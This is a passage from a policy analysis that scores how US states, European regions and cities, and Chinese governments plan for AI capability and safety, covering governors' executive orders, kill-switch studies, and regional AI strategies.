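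The definition of AGI could also matter in a bill. The memorandum describes AGI as a model that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and the staff acknowledge that experts disagree about whether it exists. If North Dakota's lawmakers used that definition to put special duties on AGI developers, the developers would say that AGI doesn't exist, and the state could spend years in court before the duties applied to anybody. California avoided this problem by defining frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, which is measurable.

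The section on the economy contains another contradiction. The staff cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that it will be profitable to use AI for only about 5% of tasks within ten years, adding roughly 1% to economic output. They also cite a survey in which 11% of nurses thought AI would meaningfully help with staff shortages within five years. These figures could be compatible with Clark's forecast if AI became excellent at AI research while most workplaces barely used it. But AI that builds better AI without human help would probably soon change the rest of the economy too. The two forecasts imply very different plans for jobs, schools and taxes, so a committee needs to know that it has been given both.

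### What the study plan does with the evidence

The proposed plan is four suggestions about what the committee "may wish to" do:

- receive information from agencies, businesses and others about AI and its effects on the state;
- monitor updates from frontier developers and new AI systems;
- evaluate the new skills that workers will need;
- discuss possible regulation.

None of them mentions human control, though it is one of the four subjects the committee has to study. The doubling time and the 60% estimate don't lead to any question, witness or deadline.

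The second suggestion, to follow what frontier developers publish, comes closest. It is worth doing, and few state committees plan to do it. But most of the memorandum's evidence already comes from developers' updates, so the committee would be collecting more of the same. It could learn more by asking the state's emergency managers what they would do about an AI system that nobody could shut down, or utilities which of their controls an AI agent can reach. It could also ask a researcher outside the companies whether 60% is reasonable.

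A more charitable reading is that the staff were being neutral, as legislative staff in most states are supposed to be. A background memorandum is meant to inform members and leave the conclusions to them, which would explain the phrase "may wish to", and the committee can call any witness it likes. So the plan is weak evidence that the staff doubted their own figures, and somewhat better evidence that nobody knew what a state should do about them. The staff's survey of existing law also suggests that nobody knew. Under the heading on AI exceeding human control, between New York's frontier law and an account of federal action against Anthropic, they describe a 2025 Oregon law that stops AI from using professional titles such as "registered nurse".

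The lack of urgency matters more because North Dakota's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. If the 2027 session passes nothing on this subject, the next regular session starts in January 2029, after the date in Clark's estimate, although leaders could recall members sooner. If the length of task that AI can finish doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold between the two sessions.

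The memorandum reaches safety level 4 because the staff explain how people might lose control of AI. But capability scores depend on actions, and every suggestion in the study plan would make sense if AI were only a writing assistant, so the memorandum is at capability level 1. No other document has as large a gap between the knowledge of AI it shows and the actions it proposes.

### Jobs and the governors' roadmap

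State governments have done more about AI's effect on jobs than about control of AI. The National Governors Association (NGA), whose members are the governors of all the states and territories, started a working group on AI and employment in January 2026. Working with the consulting firm McKinsey, it brought together governors' advisers from 27 states and territories, and it published *A Governor's Roadmap on AI and the Future of Work* on 8 December, according to the press release *NGA Releases ‘AI and the Future of Work’ Roadmap* (2026).

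The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* sets out the group's original four-part plan. The first part would describe AI technologies, their trends and their possible effects on work. The others would cover current policy, options for governors, and ways to reorganise state government's own workforce around AI. The project assumes capability level 2, because a working group on how governors should respond to AI disrupting work has little purpose unless AI replaces people in a good deal of paid work. The fourth part could go beyond North Carolina's plans, in which AI only assists state employees, because new "organizational models" would mean changing who does what.

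Several states have drawn on consulting firms' research. North Dakota's staff cited McKinsey on the value of generative AI, Mississippi's task force used a McKinsey survey, and North Carolina's council used a Boston Consulting Group forecast. These firms study how companies use AI and what they gain from it, so their figures are useful for planning a training course but much less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do in three years. States that get most of their numbers from consulting firms will tend to see AI as a matter of adoption and skills, because that is what the firms measure.

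Funding for this work is modest. In July 2026 the National Governors Association announced a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, a nonpartisan organisation that works with governors and employers, to promote state AI policy (*NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*, 2026). Divided among 50 states and five territories, that is about $18,000 each, roughly a tenth of the cost of employing one experienced analyst for a year.

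### What governors ordered in September 2026

In early September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and warned publicly that AI could become "out of control" and threaten human existence by 2030. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) reported that within weeks the governors of California, Illinois, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps. The Republican governors of Utah and Texas cracked down on data centres. Sloan also reported that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and several of the governors cited federal inaction as a reason for acting first.

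Press coverage of that month made it easy to confuse what governors required, what they asked somebody to study, and what they only declared.

| Who | Required | To be studied | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 22 September | A new AI Cabinet must write procedures for AI incidents and for protecting public assets | Safety conditions on data centres and state contracts, energy costs, strict liability for harm | Congress should hold hearings and set national standards |
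| Maryland, September | A standard review process, a task force and a dashboard, all for data centres | – | Principles on AI for communities, workers and children |
| Oregon, 23 September | Purchasing and safety standards for the frontier models that the executive branch uses | Whether a "kill switch" requirement is viable | Federal regulation would work best |

Oregon's order came closest to planning for advanced AI. Governor Tina Kotek's Executive Order 26-26 sets purchasing and safety standards for state agencies (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies*). It also directs the state to assess whether it could require a "kill switch" for frontier models, according to the governor's statement in Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026). A special power to shut a model down is useful only if the model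 can keep running without its user, so that part of the order implies AI that acts on its own, which is capability level 3. It also implies safety level 4, but only narrowly, because the state has to find out whether a safeguard against loss of control could work and does not have to provide one. Even so, the state's thinking moved a long way in a year, since the Oregon AI law that North Dakota's staff had mentioned was about nurses' titles.

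Illinois assigned the most work. Governor JB Pritzker's Executive Order 2026-07 set up a cabinet that will advise the state on preparing for AI incidents and write procedures to prevent and respond to them. The cabinet will also plan how to protect water systems, schools, public buildings and information systems from "AI-driven threats", according to the press release reprinted by Miller (2026) in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*. Its members will be outside experts and senior officials from eight agencies, including emergency management, the state police and public health. Illinois's contingency plan covers any AI incident that could endanger residents, wherever the AI comes from, while North Carolina's covers only AI systems that people in the state rely on. This broader scope puts Illinois's plan at safety level 3.

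Level 2 of the capability scale is the nearest fit for the Illinois order, but the fit is poor because the scale's lower levels describe AI at work, while the cabinet's main subject is AI as a threat. Protecting waterworks from AI makes sense only if AI can do more than write letters, but the threat could still be a human hacker using a very good AI assistant.

The cabinet also has limits. Its members are unpaid and will make policy proposals through 2027, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (2026). The order describes their subject as the "various risks posed by AI to the safety of Illinois residents" and the infrastructure they rely on, without naming any particular risk. The cabinet only has to evaluate the measures that would bind companies, such as making a data centre's tax breaks depend on safety standards. Pritzker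 went much further on television, where he called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons".

Maryland declared the most and ordered the least on AI itself. On 22 September Governor Wes Moore announced a framework that sets out his administration's "core principles" for developing, using and regulating AI, according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders*. The Banner's *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate* (2026) accurately described the announcement as a series of proposals, since principles don't oblige anybody to do anything. Moore's executive order that month was about data centres. It set up a review process for them, a task force and a dashboard, as CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* reported. He also asked lawmakers to repeal a tax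 exemption for the industry. These steps may be good policy on electricity and land use, but they would be the same if AI never improved.

### "Humans must stay in control"

On 22 November the governors' association published principles for governing AI from a bipartisan group led by Moore, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. The group's name, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, suggests that safety may not have been its founders' first priority.

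*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the governors' six principles. The federal government should handle national and international risks from the development of AI, while states stay free to protect their residents and to govern how people and organisations use it. Policy should advance innovation as well as protect the public, and workers facing disruption should get help. Safeguards should match "credible, evidence-based risks" and be reviewed regularly as the technology changes. State and federal rules shouldn't duplicate or contradict each other, or favour large companies over small ones. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, and want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

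Control isn't one of the six principles. The line that made headlines comes from Moore's statement in the National Governors Association's press release, *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026): "We agree that humans must stay in control, and we must protect our people". He went on to name workers, consumers and children. In that context, "control" might mean that a person makes the final decision about a benefits claim, or that people can shut down a system that resists. After a month of headlines about loss of control, many readers would have assumed the second. The principles don't settle which meaning is intended, and the phrase is useful to a governor who needs agreement from both parties because a labour union and an AI safety researcher can both support it.

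The principle about dividing responsibilities matters more in practice. If the federal government handles the risks of developing AI and states handle its use, then loss of control is mostly a federal problem, because it starts with how companies build and test their models. At the time, the federal government was leaving the matter to voluntary commitments. The governors asked for safety reviews of advanced models but, in the same document, gave most of the responsibility for the worst risks to a government that had shown little interest in regulating them. They had a practical reason, since, as Sloan pointed out, states have limited power over a technology that spans the country and the world.

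### Whether the governors changed their view

Dates, budgets and duties are better evidence of whether a government has changed its mind about AI than speeches are, because a change of mind should also change its plans.

| Document | Dates | Capability level | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rules in Boston, San José and Seattle | 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| Maryland's AI strategy | 2025, planning one year ahead | 1 | 2 |
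| Mississippi task force's first report | January 2026, with yearly reports until the end of 2027 | 1 | 2 |
| North Carolina's roadmap | July 2026, with last actions due in December 2028 | 2 | 2 |
| North Dakota's memorandum | July 2026, with no deadlines in the study plan | 1 | 4 |
| Illinois's order | September 2026, with proposals through 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| Oregon's order | September 2026 | 3 | 4 |
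| Governors' AI principles | November 2026, with regular reviews but no dates | 2 | 2, with a passing mention of control |
| Governors' roadmap on work | December 2026 | 2 | Outside its subject |

The dates in these documents barely moved. The independent audits of frontier developers that Illinois wrote into law in July still begin in 2028. In Maryland, a separate working group created by statute has its next report due on 1 July 2027, according to the AI Workgroup's July minutes (2026). At that meeting it was still waiting for lawmakers to choose its co-chairs, and the topics its members suggested included bias, education and economic competitiveness. The governors' roadmap on work was due in November and came out in December. The exception is California, where Governor Newsom plans an order this month that would let agencies start preparing for new AI safety bills before lawmakers have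 passed them, according to Wolffe (2026), *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*.

The budgets are for training and jobs: Mississippi's $16 million in grants, Maryland's $4 million for workers and the governors' $1 million partnership, all from before September. The Illinois cabinet has the broadest safety role of any new body in these states, and it is the one whose members are unpaid.

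Duties changed the most. Since August, Oregon's agencies have had to follow new standards when they buy and use frontier models, and Illinois has gained staff whose job is to prepare for AI incidents. These changes are small compared with the speeches, but they will probably last longer, because agencies tend to keep following a procedure after news coverage fades.

The timing suggests that most of the governors were responding to the news. Pritzker's office said his order responded to a whistleblower's resignation and to federal inaction. All four governors who took steps on AI safety that month did so within six days of one another, and they are unlikely to have independently reached the same new view of AI in one week. They were also under political pressure, because elections were coming in November and the public was increasingly worried.

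Moore offers the best evidence of a real change. He admitted to Sloan that parts of the AI order he signed in 2024 are "antiquated now" because the technology is moving so fast. He added, though, that only the operations might change and that his values "will never move". The state's definitions were already changing with the technology. Maryland's responsible AI policy now defines "agentic AI" as a system that can pursue goals "proactively and autonomously". That definition is broad enough to include capability level 3, which the 2025 strategy doesn't plan for.

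Stein's position is less clear. In July his council published a roadmap for North Carolina that left out frontier developers and catastrophic harm, but in November he helped lead a group that called for safety reviews of advanced models. He may have changed his mind, or he may think such reviews are the federal government's job and don't belong in a state roadmap. His council's second report, due in June 2027, will show whether the state's own plans begin to address the safety of advanced models.

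The news can't explain everything, however, because New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models before September, and North Dakota's committee already had its instruction to study AI exceeding human control. Somebody in those states took the danger seriously before it was a popular subject. The 2027 legislative sessions, most of which open in January, will be a better test of the governors' intentions than the autumn's announcements. The governors probably meant what they announced if Oregon's assessment of a kill switch or the Illinois cabinet's review of strict liability leads to a bill with a deadline and funding.

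## What regions, provinces and cities in Europe, Canada, Australia, India and Japan assume

The newest strategies from Scotland, Wales and Barcelona plan for less capable AI than those from North Carolina, Illinois or Oregon. The Scottish, Welsh and Barcelona governments expect AI to help their staff and worry mostly about privacy, bias and errors. A search of Scotland's action plan and risk table and the full Welsh plan found no mention of AGI, catastrophic harm or loss of control.

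The evidence is all European, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about Québec, Ontario, New South Wales, Tokyo or the Indian states, which work under different national laws and may well plan differently.

Scotland and Wales are useful cases because their strategies are recent and both governments run hospitals and schools, while the UK Parliament makes most technology law. Barcelona shows what a city plans when the EU AI Act applies to it directly, and Catalonia shows what a region does with a large budget. Germany's 16 states (*Länder*) provide the baseline because researchers studied them all at once, shortly before chatbots became popular.

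### Germany before ChatGPT

In *AI Federalism*, Jobin, Güttel and colleagues (2021) searched the websites of all 16 German *Land* governments for "Künstliche Intelligenz" (artificial intelligence) and its abbreviation "KI". Between March and September 2021 they collected 40 documents, at least one from each *Land*. Most of the dedicated AI strategies dated from 2019 or 2020, soon after the national strategy.

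The same four researchers later narrowed the set to 34 documents and labelled sentences and passages in them, developing the labels as they read. Some labels covered where a government wanted to use AI, such as in industry, research or the police. Others covered claims and promises, such as regional leadership, ethical principles or cooperation with neighbours. A third group covered how officials described AI, for example as an instrument or as a key to success.

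Research was the most common theme in the *Länder* strategies, with the economy close behind. The *Länder* wanted to move knowledge from universities into companies through hubs, platforms and networks, and then sell the results. They also matched AI to their existing industries, so Baden-Württemberg wrote about carmakers and Hesse about Frankfurt's banks. Bremen, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein each wanted a brand like "AI made in Bremen". On ethics, the strategies mostly discussed transparency, non-discrimination and consulting citizens.

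Bavaria was the most openly competitive. Its government pointed out that Baden-Württemberg planned only 20 new professorships, and that Schleswig-Holstein's €4.5 million was less than 1.5% of Bavaria's investment. That implies Bavaria was investing more than €300 million. It also called AI the steam engine of the new digital world.

This kind of coding can't show how capable a government expects AI to become. A passage about training gets the same label whether officials expect workers to learn a new tool or to lose their jobs to it. The study had no labels for definitions, forecasts or deadlines, where most of the implied assumptions appear. Its labels also came from the texts, so a subject that every *Land* left out could not become a label, and the results don't show whether any *Land* mentioned loss of control in passing. The researchers wanted to know which themes the documents discussed,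 so these limits aren't faults in the study.

### How the newer documents score

The table applies the same two scales as for the US documents.

| Government | Dates | What counts as AI | Main target | Gravest risk explained | Capability level | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | March 2026 to 2031, with updates in 2027 and 2029 | All current and emerging applications | Responsible and inclusive growth across the economy by 2031 | Misuse of personal data, gender inequality, disruption at work | 1, close to 2 | 1 |
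| Wales | November 2025, no end date | The OECD's definition | Growth, better public services and AI skills, with no date | Bias, loss of privacy and loss of public trust | 1 | 1 |
| Barcelona | March 2026, with actions to 2028 | Generative and general-purpose AI as well as older methods | Intensive but ethical use of AI in city services | Errors, bias and opacity that harm residents' rights | 1 | 1 |
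| Catalonia | Announced November 2025, running to 2030 | – | Up to €1 billion over five years | – | 1, from the announced programmes | Not scored |

### Scotland's steady growth

The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* is built around an eight-layer "AI Stack", ranging from users and skills to semiconductors, data and regulation. The glossary does not define AI, but officials write that the stack covers AI in its "broadest sense, encompassing all current and emerging applications".

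They present this as a strength because the framework can adapt as new forms of AI appear. It also means they never had to decide what they expected AI to be able to do by 2031. A skills course or a data centre fits into the stack however capable AI becomes, and no level of capability would prompt a different plan.

Lochhead (2026), the business minister who sent the strategy to the Scottish Parliament's economy committee, wrote that AI's capabilities "are increasing rapidly". In its case for change, the Scottish Government pointed to agentic and autonomous AI as a sign of how quickly new abilities were emerging. It then turned to adoption, because only 30.7% of businesses were using AI and many leaders lacked confidence in it.

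The strategy's main forecast is economic. The firm GC Insight, in a report that the development agency Scottish Enterprise commissioned, estimated that AI could add more than £23 billion a year to Scotland's output by 2035, and £140.75 billion in total between 2025 and 2035. Together, these two figures give a rough idea of the path the forecasters had in mind:

- If the yearly gain rose in a straight line from nothing in 2025 to £23 billion in 2035, the total over those 11 years would be about £127 billion.
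- If the yearly gain doubled every two years and reached the same £23 billion in 2035, the total would be only about £77 billion, because most of the gain would come at the end.

The published total is a little above the straight line, so the forecasters seem to expect steady gains from the start, with no late surge. The forecast could still be right if AI improves very quickly, since businesses may take years to adopt it. But it would be a poor guide if AI began to replace whole occupations in the early 2030s.

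Almost all of the strategy's actions are due by 2027. They include a leadership academy for small firms, short courses in AI literacy, a pilot to open up public data and a framework for using AI safely in health and social care. All of these would be sensible if AI only drafted, searched and summarised.

The Scottish Government's planned Future Jobs Panel, which will assess AI's effect on the workforce, comes closest to capability level 2 but falls short of it. The government's premise, that AI "may change roles, increase skills demands and create uncertainty", is milder than the premise of the US governors' working group on jobs, which got a 2, and the panel would be worth having even if nobody lost a job. Another reader could reasonably give it a 2.

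Lochhead's letter goes a little further than the strategy. He wrote that a government automation centre was responsible for rolling out "agentic services at scale" and was leading work on a national framework for buying them. But the one tool he described in detail, ScotRedact, finds personal information in documents for staff to remove, and a person always makes the final decision. If the framework limits what an agent may do without approval, Scotland will have an action at capability level 3.

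The government also promised regular progress reports, with full updates in 2027 and 2029, so the gap between major reviews grows from one year to two. At METR's doubling time from November 2026, 3.6 months, the length of task AI can finish would grow about a hundredfold between the two updates. One outcome promised for 2031 is that people will understand what AI "can and cannot do". Anyone who writes teaching materials for that in 2027 will have to rewrite them often.

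Scottish officials listed seven main risks: privacy, effects on workers, environmental damage, demand for renewable energy, gender inequality, too little domestic computing, and disruption to particular sectors. The list mentions cyber resilience only as part of the response to the privacy risk, so it is recorded as a note beside the safety level and not scored as a 2. The officials acknowledged that they didn't yet know all the risks, so worse ones could be added later, but the strategy doesn't assign anyone to look for them.

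### Wales's forecast for 2035

The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, published on 12 November 2025, uses the OECD's definition of AI. Under that definition, an AI system works out from its input what to produce, which could be a forecast, a piece of text, some advice or a decision, and systems "vary in their levels of autonomy". This definition covers an agent that works for days by itself.

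But the Welsh officials then explained that their plan was about AI "in all its forms" and listed three: perception, prediction and generating content. None of these involves taking action, so the plan is not about agents, though the definition would allow for them.

The officials also described AI's history as waves of excitement followed by "AI winters", when interest and funding fell sharply. This account is accurate and a useful warning against hype, but it may have encouraged them to treat the current wave as one more cycle. Elsewhere, though, they wrote that AI was rapidly changing how people live and work.

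The plan has no dated targets for capability or adoption. Its most prominent forecast, from research for the UK government, is that by 2035 about 10 million UK workers would use AI in some part of their job and another 3.9 million would work directly in AI. Since about 34 million people work in the UK, this implies that roughly 20 million, or six in ten, would have no AI in their jobs. That forecast of AI use looks low, because fewer than half of Welsh businesses reported using no AI in 2025, according to the survey that the Welsh officials cite. The forecast also counts only jobs that exist, so it doesn't estimate how many AI might remove.

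Most of the planned actions are about skills and public services. The Welsh Government wants to train public and third-sector workers, possibly through an AI college, and evaluate the transcription tools that social workers already use. It also plans a register of public-sector AI systems and may build a chatbot for its statistics website. It wants pupils to learn skills "such as prompt engineering". These plans all fit capability level 1.

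Officials had one idea that might help them notice a big change in AI, which was to scan the horizon so that planning could respond to "emerging AI capabilities". The plan lists this as a goal, but none of the actions listed below it cover horizon scanning. Officials expected the plan to evolve continually but set no date for reviewing it. Public bodies are supposed to work out their own timelines and funding.

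This is more surprising in Wales than it would be elsewhere. The Welsh Government writes that, under the Well-being of Future Generations Act, every decision about adopting AI must take account of future generations, so officials there have a stronger legal reason than most to ask what AI might be like in 2045. In this plan they applied the duty to sustainability, equality and prosperity, and only to the AI that Wales itself adopts.

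### Barcelona's agents and Catalonia's billion euros

The Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026) succeeds the city's 2021 strategy and contains 37 actions under 21 objectives. It describes general-purpose models as able to perform a wide variety of distinct tasks competently. This description is close to the wording of the EU AI Act and more accurate than "narrow AI", as officials in Mississippi and North Dakota labeled such models.

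The city also reports how well some of its tools work, which few governments do. It says about half of the labels on residents' complaints used to be wrong, and that a machine-learning system now gets more than 85% right. Social services officials trained an algorithm on 200,000 interviews to identify a person's problems and suggest help, and they compare its suggestions with professionals' decisions. Publishing that comparison every year would give the city its own measure of how close AI is to doing the professionals' job.

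For 2026 to 2028, Barcelona wants "intelligent agents" to help residents with paperwork and "expert agents" to speed up business licences. A fairly capable licensing agent might read a café's application, ask the owner for a missing fire certificate, compare the building plans with the rules and draft a decision. But the city's plan would also make sense if the agent only did the first draft, and the city wants real and effective human supervision, in proportion to the risk. So these plans are also at capability level 1, though they could move up without any change to the text.

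The supervision rule is stricter than the usual "human in the loop" requirement. Supervisors must have the authority and competence to spot risks and prevent harm, and the city wants supervision at every stage of a system's life. But the rule applies only to systems the city uses, and the harms officials describe at the start of the action plan are errors, bias and opacity, which fall under safety level 1.

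Catalonia's regional government plans to spend far more. Its president, Salvador Illa, announced in November 2025 that a new strategy would mobilise up to €1 billion over five years, according to *Catalonia launches €1 billion AI Strategy* (2025). *Catalonia to invest €1bn in artificial intelligence schemes until 2030* (Altes Safont, 2025) reported that the money would go towards a publicly owned cloud service, faster networks and new university degrees in AI. These investments are sensible for almost any future, so it is hard to infer from them which future Catalonia expects. Computing power, for example, is useful whether AI writes letters or does research. The new degrees will take several years to produce graduates, who will start looking for work around the time the strategy ends.

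### A search for AGI, catastrophe and loss of control

The Scottish and Welsh texts are easy to search because they are in English. The search results for the Scottish text cover the case for change, action plan, risk table and glossary, and those for the Welsh text cover the whole plan.

| Search term | Scotland | Wales |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, general intelligence, superintelligence | None | None |
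| Catastrophe, catastrophic | None | None |
| Loss of control | None; "control" refers to holding one's own data, computing and models | None |
| Existential | Once, about the importance of having domestic AI | None |
| Systemic risk | Once, about the cost of complying with EU law | None |
| Agentic, autonomous | One sentence in the case for change, plus examples from industry | Only "autonomy", in the OECD definition |

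Scottish officials used "existential" and "control" for a different worry. They cited a McKinsey survey in which 71% of global leaders called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country runs for itself, an "existential or strategic imperative". That worry is about having too little AI. By "control", they meant that Scotland shouldn't depend on foreign companies for its models and data.

The Scottish Government's list of Scottish AI pioneers includes Geoffrey Hinton, who studied for his doctorate in Edinburgh and has warned since 2023 that people could lose control of AI. It also includes Amanda Askell, a Dundee graduate who helped create Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses to train models to follow written principles. The government praised Hinton for his Nobel Prize and Askell for influencing how advanced AI behaves, but it didn't explain why either might think its behaviour needs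 so much attention.

One Catalan document did deal with severe risks from advanced AI, though its title barely suggests this. In April 2025 the region's interior department, the Departament d'Interior i Seguretat Pública, which is responsible for the police, published a two-page note on its security blog titled *Els cinc grans reptes de seguretat davant la Intel·ligència Artificial Generativa* ("The five big security challenges of generative artificial intelligence"). The note summarises a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. According to the note, the arrival of generative AI is a real possibility that US security officials should take seriously.

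That makes no sense as a warning about generative AI, which had been widely used for more than two years. The RAND paper is about artificial *general* intelligence, and its five problems include amateurs making weapons of mass destruction and artificial entities that act on their own. The mistake probably came from the abbreviation. In Catalan, "IAG" can stand for either *intel·ligència artificial general* or *intel·ligència artificial generativa*, and Spanish and French have the same problem. So a search for "AGI" in these languages can miss a relevant text, and a search for "IAG" will find many irrelevant ones.

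The note also shows that a regional government can receive a warning without anyone there recognising it. A police planner who read the title would have expected a note about deepfakes and chatbots.

### Are they leaving these risks to national governments and the EU?

This explanation has good legal support. GovInsider's *Governing AI in the legislative gap* points out that Scotland is responsible for health and education, but only Westminster can regulate the underlying technology. It adds that Scotland was largely absent from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, even though it had published an AI strategy before the UK did. The German *Länder* had similarly left most of the legal questions to the federal government in 2021. The Basque Government's *Estrategia de Gobierno de la IA* takes its framework from the European Commission's AI strategy of April 2018, published more than four years before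 ChatGPT was released.

The explanation fits Barcelona fairly well. The EU AI Act is binding and covers general-purpose models, and city officials mention those rules specifically. The EU's code of practice for such models already covers loss of control. The city can reasonably leave the regulation of developers to the EU and concentrate on its own systems, and its strategy includes an action to align its rules for algorithms with the Act. The region does much the same. An annex to the Generalitat de Catalunya's *Marc de gestió de riscos d’intel·ligència artificial* sets out risks and controls for each stage of an AI system's life, to help the government manage its own AI.

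That explanation works less well for Scotland and Wales. If a government were relying on London to handle the worst risks, it would probably say so, or at least press London to do the job. The Scottish Government presses London to put the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI into UK law, adopt rules closer to the EU's, and speed up connections to the electricity grid, but its requests don't include safety testing of frontier models.

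The Scottish Government wants to be closer to the EU mainly for trade. Its officials explain that the EU AI Act puts legal duties on general-purpose models and classifies some of them as presenting "systemic risk", which is the part of the Act meant for large-scale harm. They argue that Scottish companies selling into Europe will find it harder to prove that they comply if the UK has no similar law. The Welsh Government's summary of the Act lists four categories, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and leaves out general-purpose models. This omission suggests that the Welsh Government isn't counting on European rules to prevent a catastrophe, since the rules on general-purpose models are the ones meant to do that.

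Neither the Scottish section on regulation nor the Welsh section on governance mentions the UK's AI Security Institute, the national body that tests advanced models. Naming it would have shown that officials knew whose job this was. Scottish officials also describe the UK's approach as having no statutory duties, so anyone who left these risks to the UK government would be relying on one that has no law for dealing with them.

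Governments that leave AI regulation to others may still have to deal with the consequences. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, the Scottish and Welsh health services would have to treat the patients, whoever regulated the model. Hospitals can plan for that, or for a long computer failure, without any power over AI companies. So these governments' limited powers explain why they haven't written rules for developers, but not why their strategies contain no emergency planning.

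### Do they expect AI to remain an ordinary technology?

The plans fit this explanation better than the speeches do. In the Welsh figures for 2035, most workers are without AI, and the Scottish forecast shows the gains arriving steadily. Barcelona's officials call AI a valuable tool. The courses in all three places assume that people will still operate the technology and will have time to learn how before it changes.

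However, these ministers' language suggests that they don't see AI as ordinary. The Scottish Government calls AI "the great disruptor" and an accelerating technology, and the Welsh Government writes of an economic arms race. Private investors in Scotland also expect a great deal of demand, and have committed more than £8 billion to a single AI zone in Lanarkshire. By comparison, the government's programme to help small firms adopt AI cost £1 million and engaged just over 500 of them.

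These positions are compatible if officials expect AI to spread quickly without changing much in kind. The urgent task is then to help businesses and public services catch up, which is the aim of most of the actions. That expectation was reasonable in 2021. By March 2026, when Scotland and Barcelona published their strategies, METR's time horizon had already reached about 12 hours, and officials had less excuse for leaving open what the next five years might bring.

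Another explanation probably accounts for as much of the silence as either of these. The strategies came from economic and digital departments, which were asked economic and digital questions. Lochhead was replying to an inquiry into AI and the Scottish economy. The committee's 17 points covered matters such as training, data, funding, small firms and the creative industries, and none was about misuse, disasters or control of AI. The strategy's advisory group consisted of two professors and four people from companies and start-up organisations. In Wales, the minister for the economy, energy and planning wrote the foreword.

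The Catalan note supports this, because it came from a department that deals with security. Its staff came across a paper on dangerous AI in their ordinary work and thought it was worth two pages, even under the wrong name. Scotland's 2027 update would be a good time to bring in people with similar jobs, such as emergency planners and public health officials. They could add risks to the strategy's list that its business advisers had little reason to think about.

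## What Chinese provinces and cities and the Gulf emirates assume

Chinese cities and Abu Dhabi make bolder claims about AI than most of the American and European governments covered above, and some of their plans assume more capable AI. Beijing wants laboratories that run without people in them, which puts it at capability level 3, the same as Oregon. But some of the boldest wording comes from translation, and officials chose many of the numbers to please a higher level of government.

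### "General artificial intelligence" in Beijing

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) seriously. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it on 23 May, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023).

The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) called the technology "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in its own English version of the measures. But CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in the title of the same measures. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, explains that either translation can be right, depending on context. The two terms mean very different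 things, since a chatbot like ChatGPT counts as general-purpose even though its results are uneven. Heide also quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is vague enough to fit either term.

The rest of the text is a better guide to what officials meant by AGI. Six of the 21 measures are about using the technology in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, driving and city management. AGI did not exist in 2023, so officials must have meant general-purpose models. The measure on city management even switches to "large models" halfway through. In the eleventh measure, though, the city wanted to build basic theory for the technology and explore routes such as brain-inspired AI, which makes more sense as a search for AGI.

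The choice of translation changes the score a lot. AGI could work for days without supervision, as a person can, so a city that planned to use it in its offices would be at capability level 3 or higher. A city that planned to use chatbots to answer enquiries and AI to help doctors with diagnoses would be at level 1, where the 2023 measures belong. A government's search for AGI is noted beside the score but doesn't change it, because governments often pay for research that they don't expect to succeed soon.

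The same check works on other Chinese plans. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, a plan for AI in robots, describes such robots as an important route to achieving 通用人工智能. The term must mean AGI there, because the plan treats it as something not yet achieved. In 2023, Guangdong province used the term for an industry in which it wanted to lead the country, according to InvestHK's *Guangdong issued “22 Implementation Opinions*. There it seems to mean general-purpose models, because an industry needs products it can sell now. Shenzhen's 2025 action plan, which the news site Laoyaoba published, mentions the "strategic opportunity" of 通用人工智能 and then sets a target of more than 3,000 AI companies by 2026, so it probably means general-purpose models too.

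Shanghai's wording is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the city called for faster development of a "new generation of general artificial intelligence", according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026). The phrase suggests that an older generation of general AI already exists, but "new generation" has been a stock phrase in Chinese AI policy since 2017.

### Empty laboratories and one-person companies

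In the Beijing Municipal Government's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, officials assume much more capable AI than they did in 2023. They do so even though the plan uses 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) only once, in the name of an existing partnership programme.

Beijing wants "lights-out laboratories", a term borrowed from factories automated enough to run in the dark. A separate plan for 2026 to 2028 also calls for autonomous laboratories and research agents (Beijing Municipal Government, *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)*, 2026). Such laboratories depend on AI that can run experiments for long stretches without anyone checking each step, so Beijing's plans assume AI at capability level 3.

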